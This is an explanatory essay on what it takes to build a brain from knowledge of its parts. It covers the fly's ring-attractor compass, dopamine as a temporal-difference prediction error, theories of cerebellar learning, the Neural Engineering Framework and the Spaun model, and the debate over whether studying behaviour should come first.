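In a 2011 exchange in *MIT Technology Review*, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that brain research would run into a "complexity brake", because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to explain it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as they feared, because its design fits in the genome. He estimated that the genome without its repetition would come to only about 50 million bytes, and that the part concerning the brain, roughly half, would be smaller than many computer programs.

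A short recipe can still be very hard to find. The settings of Thompson's circuit take up 225 bytes, about a hundred-thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain's design. Researchers had both the settings and the chip but still could not fully explain how the circuit worked.

The recipe can also be hard to run. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* that describing how to grow a brain takes very little information, but that nobody can predict the outcome without growing it. The recipe also depends on the machinery that carries it out. In a comment on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a reader points out that an alien with a piece of human DNA and no instructions for interpreting it could not build a human. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes leave out the egg cell, the womb and the physics of growing tissue, and running the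 recipe on a computer would require simulating whatever parts of these matter. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) presents the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm.

These difficulties mainly affect people who want the brain's own recipe, because someone who wants a particular ability can use any recipe that produces it. Hiesinger thinks artificial networks will also need growth and evolutionary selection to come close to human-like intelligence, but engineers have made a lot of progress with networks that they laid out by hand and then trained.

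### What the search needs besides neurons

A builder who lets learning or evolution find the arrangement doesn't have to know it in advance, but still needs a learning rule, a goal and an environment. A model of the neuron provides none of these. Engineers who built neuromorphic chips found that accurate artificial neurons did not give them a learning rule that works in large networks.

The small network with four connections shows why the goal has to come from outside. If the correct answer had been 3 instead of 1, the error would have been −1, and all four gradients would have had the opposite sign. The network would then have changed in the opposite direction, even though it started with the same units, connections and input.

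Choosing a goal can take a lot of work. Thompson's first scoring formula gave a small score to useless circuits that connected the input directly to the output, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on these circuits until he corrected the formula. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that the brain's secret is its reward functions, the internal signals that guide what it learns, rather than its architecture. If he is right, a builder who knew how the cortex learns could still lack much of what makes it learn the right things. Byrnes agrees that the cortex needs such guidance, for example to treat human speech as important, and expects the older brain regions that provide it to be much harder to explain. But he doubts that a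 builder must understand all of them to make a generally intelligent machine.

The environment determines what learning or evolution can discover. Language models learn from text in which people have recorded a great deal about the world. Thompson's circuit evolved in response to two tones and the temperature of a laboratory. When he opened the windows on a cool evening, the chip cooled to 23.5 degrees, colder than it had been during evolution, and its output for the slower tone began to flicker.

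## How parts have been tied to tasks

A learning procedure can find an arrangement of parts that works but that nobody can explain. In a few cases, neuroscientists have shown how particular neurons carry out a particular task in enough detail that a programmer could reuse the method.

### The fly's compass

A walking fly has to keep track of which way it is facing, even when it cannot see a landmark. It can do this by adding up its turns. A fly that turns 90 degrees left and then 30 degrees right is facing 60 degrees left of its starting direction. Its brain has to store an angle and change it at a rate proportional to the fly's turning speed. It also has to correct the angle when a landmark comes into view, because small errors accumulate.

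In the 1980s James Ranck found neurons in rats that each fire when the head points in a particular direction. To explain them, William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and others proposed networks called ring attractors in the 1990s, about twenty years before anyone observed one operating in a fly. Each neuron in the ring stands for one direction, and a group of neighbouring active neurons, called the bump, marks the current heading. Active neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the whole ring.

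A ring of 16 threshold units, each covering 22.5 degrees, is enough to show how the bump stays in place. Suppose each active unit adds 5 to its own total and to each neighbour's, and subtracts 2 from the total of every unit in the ring. A unit fires at the next step if its total is at least 3. If units 5, 6 and 7 are active, unit 6 has a total of 15 − 6, or 9, and units 5 and 7 have 10 − 6, or 4. Units 4 and 8 have only 5 − 6, or −1. The same three units fire again at every step, with no input from outside. If a stray unit also fires on the far side of the ring, inhibition silences it and units 5 and 7 at the next step. Unit 6 keeps firing and reactivates units 5 and 7 one step later.

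To move the bump, the theory adds a second set of cells that are active only while the animal turns in one direction. Each of them passes the activity of one ring unit to the next unit along. If this adds 4 to the next unit's total, the totals change as follows:

| Unit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | −1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| First step of a turn | −1 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 3 | −6 |
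| Second step of a turn | −3 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

At the first step, unit 8 reaches the threshold and joins the bump. Four active units produce more inhibition than three, so unit 5 drops out at the second step. The bump now covers units 6, 7 and 8, so the stored heading has changed by 22.5 degrees. A mirror-image set of cells moves the bump the other way.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded a bump of this kind. They held a fly under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and watched its compass neurons, or E-PG neurons, which had been made to glow when active. These neurons send branches to the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure that *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* describes as having 16 wedges. A single bump moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. According to *Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying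 spatial orientation in fruit flies*, it moves in the opposite direction to the body, much as a landmark moves across the fly's view. The bump stayed in place when the fly stopped, and kept tracking turns in the dark.

The recordings did not show that the ring itself calculated the heading, since it could have been displaying one calculated elsewhere. The theory predicts that activity in the shifting cells should lead the bump as they push it. The fly has suitable cells, called P-EN neurons, and *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reported that their activity in the ellipsoid body does lead that of the compass neurons. In 2017 Jonathan Green and colleagues stimulated P-EN neurons artificially, and the bump moved to where the theory predicted. The same year, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to start a second bump elsewhere in the ring. The original bump disappeared,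 as one would expect if the active neurons inhibit the whole ring.

In 2018 Ysabel Giraldo and colleagues tested the role of compass neurons in behaviour by silencing them in flies that were steering by an artificial sun. Normal flies can hold a course at any angle to the sun, but these flies could only head towards it. They could still fly and see the sun, so the silenced cells evidently mattered for keeping a chosen heading.

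The fly's wiring also fits the ring attractor theory. Compass neurons excite P-EN neurons, which connect back to the ring one step along, and other cells spread inhibition widely. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes the circuit as having both the connections and the activity of a ring attractor. Nobody has yet been able to measure the corresponding connections in mammals, although the theory began with work on rats.

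The model neurons needed little detail to produce a bump. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* connected integrate-and-fire neurons according to the fly's anatomy and obtained a bump with a wide range of settings, even when simpler, non-spiking units replaced the neurons. Precision is harder to achieve. The small ring in the table can store only a limited set of headings, whereas a real fly's bump seems to move smoothly. The work on continuous variables showed mathematically that even very small networks can store a continuous angle, but only if their connection strengths, which a wiring map would not have revealed, are finely tuned. The need for fine tuning makes these networks sensitive to noise.

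The model that combined landmarks with motion produced a bump about 83 degrees wide when a fly would have seen a single bar, almost exactly the width that Seelig and Jayaraman had measured. The modellers had chosen the strength of the excitation to match that width, so the agreement did not test the model. The experiments that moved the bump are much better evidence.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

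Another theory that reached the brain from outside concerns dopamine, a neuromodulator that certain cells in the midbrain release. An animal benefits from learning which events predict a reward. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a procedure for this called temporal-difference learning, drawing on psychologists' studies of animals. It compares what the learner expected with what happens next:

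δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. V(now) is the total future reward the learner expected a moment ago, and V(next) is what it expects after the latest event. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error, and the learner corrects V(now) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. If γ is 0.9 and each correction is half the error, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and eventually to 1. Since nothing predicts the light, the expected reward just before it stays at 0. The errors are:

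| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.9 | 0 |
| After long training, without juice | 0.9 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had seen much the same pattern in monkeys. Their dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, the neurons responded to the signal that predicted the juice rather than to the juice. If the juice failed to come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the formula accounts for all three observations, although inspecting a dopamine neuron's membrane would not have suggested the subtraction it contains.

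The close match to existing recordings did not prove that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this using an effect called blocking. Once a rat knows that a sound predicts sugar, it learns little about a second signal added to the sound, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. The researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived, which imitated a prediction error. The rats then learned about the second signal.

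Dopamine may carry more than this formula describes. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research suggesting that dopamine signals also support learning well beyond attaching a value to a cue for reward. The main recent challenge concerns the pace of learning. In standard models, an animal learns from each pairing of a cue and a reward, so it should learn more in an hour if it gets more pairings. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reported that, under many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was instead proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes gets a tenth as many rewards as one rewarded every minute but learns ten times as much from each, so both learn about the same amount in an hour.

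The researchers explain this with a model called ANCCR, in which an animal that receives a reward works out which earlier events tend to come before rewards, instead of comparing the reward with a forecast. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes dopamine in this model as signalling a causal association. The animal's memory of earlier events also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

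Qian and colleagues offer evidence for prediction errors. They gave animals extra rewards that did not follow the signal the animals had learned. These rewards weakened the learned association more when they came without warning than when another signal announced them. The researchers argued that only prediction explains the difference, since an announced reward is less surprising. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two signals as alike. If so, a signal still came before every announced reward, and learning by looking back from each reward to what preceded it would also preserve the association.

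Either account could be right about that experiment, but the timing result is harder to reconcile with the standard theory. A modeller could keep the formula by making the size of each correction depend on the time between rewards, but would then have to explain that dependence. The dispute is unusually precise because both sides have procedures for predicting what the same cells should do.

### The cerebellum

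Researchers have studied the wiring of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, for much longer than they have studied the fly's compass, but they have not agreed on how the region works. By the 1960s John Eccles and others had described the wiring, which repeats the same pattern throughout. Mossy fibres bring in information about the body and the senses. They excite huge numbers of tiny granule cells, whose outputs, the parallel fibres, run across the branches of large Purkinje cells and connect to them. *How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* gives a figure of about 150,000 of these connections per Purkinje cell. Each Purkinje cell also receives a single climbing fibre, which can make thousands of synapses on it and reliably sets off a distinctive burst called a complex spike.

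This contrast between many weak inputs and one powerful one led Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 to propose that the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* notes that they built their theories on the findings of Eccles and his colleagues. In both theories, the parallel fibres carry information about what is happening, and the climbing fibre signals a mistake, which changes the parallel-fibre synapses that were active at the time. Marr thought these synapses would strengthen, and Albus thought they would weaken. In the early 1980s Masao Ito and colleagues found that they weaken.

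The theory works well for a simple reflex. If a puff of air hits an animal's eye shortly after a light comes on, the animal learns to blink at the light. *Cerebellum-inspired neural network of supervised learning with tensor-based sparse coding* describes the standard explanation:

1. The light activates a particular set of parallel fibres.
2. The puff activates the climbing fibre, which weakens the synapses from those parallel fibres to the Purkinje cell.
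3. The light now excites the Purkinje cell less than before.
4. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells that drive the blink, so with less inhibition the eye closes before the puff arrives.

This was a success for people who reason from circuits, because the theory came from the wiring and experimenters found the predicted kind of change at the predicted synapse about a decade later. Problems arose when researchers asked exactly what the circuit learns and whether the same method could control complicated movements.

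Researchers still disagree about the teaching signal that climbing fibres carry. A climbing fibre seems either to fire or not, so it could signal that a movement was wrong but not by how much or in which direction. Najafi and Medina (2013), in *Beyond "all-or-nothing" climbing fibers*, traced the argument back to Marr's paper and wrote that it still polarised the field. They argued that the fibres' signals are graded. *Learning from the past* reports that the signal also contains traces of earlier errors.

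Weakening synapses is also not enough, because a cell that can only reduce its response cannot undo a correction that went too far. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* notes that biologists have since found many other kinds of synaptic change in the cerebellum, and proposes that the circuit learns from reward and punishment, not from a teacher's corrections. Marr's assumption that each granule cell detects a combination of mossy-fibre signals is also in doubt. *Cerebellar cortical neuron responses evoked from the spinal border cell tract* found granule cells that responded so strongly to one pathway that most or all of their inputs probably came from it, though the researchers had no recordings from inside the most responsive cells. A cell whose four inputs carry nearly the same signal cannot pick out a distinctive combination.

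*Cerebellar learning using perturbations* identifies a deeper problem with the standard theory. In a simulation, learning according to that theory reduced the average error of a group of output cells but not the size of each cell's error. If one cell fires five spikes too many and another fires five too few, their average error is zero, so a teaching signal based only on the average would correct neither cell. The paper proposes that the cerebellum instead makes small random changes and learns from whether the movement gets better or worse.

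From the task of the fly's compass, researchers can infer that its cells should represent an angle and how that angle should change when the fly turns. The cerebellum's task, "coordinate movement", is much less specific. It leaves open what error each Purkinje cell is supposed to reduce, so several learning rules remain compatible with the same regular wiring.

### Solving for the connections

Some modellers avoid this uncertainty by choosing the task first and then calculating the connections. Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson developed a general method for this, the Neural Engineering Framework. *Serendipitous Offline Learning in a Neuromorphic Robot* calls it a "neural compiler", because a person supplies the procedure and the software turns it into a network. McCulloch and Pitts built networks for statements about which inputs had fired, while the framework works with quantities such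 as position or speed.

The first step is to encode a quantity x in the firing of a group of neurons. As *Computational modeling of spatiotemporal afterimage visual perception with spiking neural networks* sets out, the activity of neuron i is

aᵢ = Gᵢ(αᵢ eᵢ·x + Jᵢ)

The encoder eᵢ is the direction of x that the neuron responds to most strongly, αᵢ is the neuron's sensitivity, and Jᵢ is a constant background input. Gᵢ is the neuron model, which converts the total input into spikes and can be an integrate-and-fire model or a more detailed one.

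The second step is to find numbers called decoders, one for each neuron, that recover x or some function of it from the activity. The software tries many values of x and chooses the decoders dᵢ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ (f(x) − Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ)²

The outer sum covers the sample values of x and the inner one covers the neurons. This is ordinary least squares, the method statisticians use to fit a line to points.

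The last step removes the need for a separate decoding device. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next group is the sensitivity and encoder of neuron j multiplied by the decoder of neuron i:

wⱼᵢ = αⱼ eⱼ·dᵢ

An example with two neurons shows how this fits together. Suppose one neuron fires at 50 + 50x spikes a second and the other at 50 − 50x, where x is between −1 and 1. Decoders of 0.01 and −0.01 recover x exactly. When x is 0.4, the rates are 70 and 30, and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Suppose a neuron in the next group has a sensitivity of 50 and prefers negative values, so its encoder is −1. The connections to it should then have strengths of −0.5 and 0.5. Its input is −35 + 15 = −20, which equals 50 × (−1) × 0.4.

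To pass on 2x instead of x, the designer doubles the decoders. These two neurons could not compute x², because their firing rates change linearly with x and a sum of linear functions is also linear. A larger group could approximate x² if its neurons began to fire at different values of x. Neuron models therefore limit what a network can compute, but they don't determine which function f it computes. The designer could make the group store a value by feeding its output back to its input, or build a compass by making the feedback rotate a point around a circle.

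### Spaun and where its abilities came from

The most ambitious early product of this method was Spaun, which Eliasmith (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, presented with six co-workers. It has 2.5 million spiking neurons. It sees images of 28 by 28 pixels and writes its answers with a simulated arm that has mass and inertia. It can do eight tasks:

- copy a handwritten digit in the same style
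- recognise a digit and write it in its own handwriting
- find which of three choices pays best, even when the odds change
- repeat a list of digits
- count on from a given number
- say which digit is at a given place in a list, or where a given digit is
- work out a rule from examples, such as 0 0 7 4 becoming 7 4
- complete number patterns like those in intelligence tests, such as 1 2 3, 5 6 7, 3 4 ?

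A letter and number in the input specify Spaun's task. A model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, directs information between the other parts, so the same circuits serve several tasks. To remember a list, for example, Spaun represents each digit and each place in the list by its own pattern of activity. It combines each digit's pattern with the pattern for its place, and adds the combinations together. To recall the third digit, it reverses the combination for the third place. The other digits act as noise, so longer lists are harder to remember accurately.

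Spaun recognised 94 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, compared with about 98 per cent for people. It scored 88 per cent on the pattern puzzles after an adjustment for guessing, close to the human average of 89. Like people, it remembered the first and last items in a list best. Eliasmith compared its accuracy with 22 averages from a study of human memory, and 17 of them fell within the model's margin of error.

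Spaun's critics pointed out that people had designed it to have these abilities. Conscious Entities (2012), a blog about the philosophy of mind, called Spaun an odd mixture, realistic in some ways and just designed to work in others. Spaun can't learn a completely new task, as Eliasmith acknowledged in the original paper. Markram, whose own Blue Brain model had much more realistic neurons, said in Science News' *Simulated brain mimics human quirks* that Spaun ignored important properties of neurons. "It is not a brain model," he said. The neuroscientist Christian Machens was more favourable, because Spaun does something, unlike other large simulations.

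Eliasmith answered that some of Spaun's quirks were not designed. Like people, Spaun takes longer to count to higher numbers, which he told Science News his team "couldn't program in". That example is not very strong, since any machine that counts one step at a time takes longer to reach higher numbers. The pattern of Spaun's memory errors, with more mistakes in the middle of a list, is better evidence. But *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition*, which presents a model built in the same framework, notes that tests of Spaun covered only local neural effects and general features of behaviour, and two quite different designs could both produce that pattern of errors.

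The critics are right that Spaun's abilities came from its designers. Eliasmith wrote that a biologically plausible rule could learn the connections, but his team used more efficient optimisation methods, and people chose the functions that the connections compute. Spaun is therefore weak evidence that brains work this way. Its success with simple neurons is still good evidence about what a builder needs, because it depended on somebody deciding how to do each task. *Nengo*, a paper on the software behind Spaun, argues that cognition has not emerged from large models based on biological data and may never do so. The paper comes from a competing camp, but the history of detailed simulations supports its claim that cognition has not yet emerged from them.

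The approach is hard to extend to everything a brain does. *Building a Behaving Brain* estimates that Spaun represents about 20 of the brain's roughly 1,000 areas. In *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith later described a version with 6.3 million neurons, 20 billion connections and several new abilities, including adapting to changes in how its arm moves. For each kind of ability, people still had to work out either a procedure or a way for the model to learn it.

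### What the successful explanations share

The explanations of the compass and of dopamine both began with a precisely defined task. Each proposed a procedure for doing the task and predicted what particular cells should do if the brain used that procedure. Experimenters then changed the activity of those cells and got the predicted result.

Each ingredient rules out a different mistake. Without a stated task, researchers can't tell which features of the activity matter. They can't work out the procedure from the task alone, since a fly could in principle store its heading in the firing rate of one neuron instead of the position of a bump of activity. A procedure that yields no predictions about cells may describe behaviour well without resembling the brain, which is a concern about Spaun. Recordings alone can mislead because cells may follow a calculation that happens elsewhere. In the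 game chip, transistors tuned to the brightness of the screen did not set it.

Even together, these four explanations are incomplete. The formula for prediction errors does not specify how the brain calculates V, and different circuits could do the subtraction. But the explanations are useful to a builder in a way that a list of neurons is not. Programmers have used temporal-difference learning to train computers to play games without any dopamine.

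### Whether behaviour has to come first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that researchers should usually analyse behaviour before looking for the neurons responsible. They accept that experiments on neurons can reveal causes. But someone may know exactly which cells to switch on to produce an action and still not know the rules for making a robot perform it.

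Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can find a mouse in the dark by comparing when a sound reaches each ear. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a procedure for this. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of cells, each of which responds most when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the signals meet at the cell whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer. The position of the most active cell therefore shows where the sound came from. Decades later, experimenters found cells and delays in the owl that largely matched this account. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have reached such a complete explanation just by recording and staining cells. They add that gerbils do the same task with a different procedure, so even a full account of the owl's circuit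 would describe only one way to do it.

Researchers can choose the wrong stimulus if they have not studied an animal's natural behaviour closely enough, as happened with electric fish. These fish produce an electric field and sense objects that distort it. Experimenters used to distort the field around the whole body, but a fish interprets this as a message from another fish. They started using small local distortions only after researchers had tracked fish hunting in three dimensions and calculated the signals that prey produce. They then discovered that the fish's hindbrain processes the two kinds of signal differently.

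Krakauer and colleagues also criticise work on the cerebellum for this reason. Experimenters often study it by disturbing people's movements and watching them adapt. Behavioural studies have shown that people adapt in several ways at once, by correcting errors, repeating what was rewarded and deliberately changing their aim. Together, these can look like a single learning rule. A researcher who tried to explain all of the adaptation by the cerebellum's wiring might therefore be trying to explain something the cerebellum doesn't do.

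The neuroscientist György Buzsáki prefers to start from the brain. In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), he argues that words such as "attention" and "imagination" come from philosophy and everyday speech, and that each need not have a separate brain mechanism. His example is the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. His first mentor believed that the rhythm accompanied an animal's response to something new, while another researcher linked it to voluntary movement. When an experiment found the rhythm in an animal that was not moving, supporters of the movement theory could reply that the animal was planning to move. Others linked the rhythm to attention, memory and much else. After fifty years and hundreds of experiments, researchers still did not agree on how to describe it.

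Buzsáki suggests recording from large groups of neurons and using their activity to classify behaviour. For example, if the firing of a cell's neighbours predicts its spikes much better than the animal's position does, position is an incomplete description of what the cell responds to. Comparing the two predictions would let researchers measure how wrong their labels are.

Poeppel, one of Krakauer's co-authors, and Adolfi (2020) replied in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* that he was criticising everyday words, which careful psychologists no longer rely on. Speech researchers, for instance, work with syllables and smaller units of sound, for which they have independent evidence. Poeppel and Adolfi contrast two questions, "What is a mechanism for X?" and "What is Y a mechanism for?" For the owl, asking the second question would mean noticing that certain cells receive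 signals through fibres of systematically different lengths, and then wondering why. They argue that nobody would have measured those lengths so carefully without already having a behaviour in mind.

Buzsáki's warning about vague labels is sound, but it is also a reason to define tasks better. The compass did not have this problem, because a heading is an angle that anyone can measure. But its history does not fit a strict rule that behaviour comes first. Ranck came across head-direction cells while recording from rats for another purpose, and the theory of the ring followed. Similarly, in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place, and a theory of the hippocampus as a map came later. In both cases a surprising recording suggested a task, but researchers could recognise the task only because they were also watching what the animal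 did.
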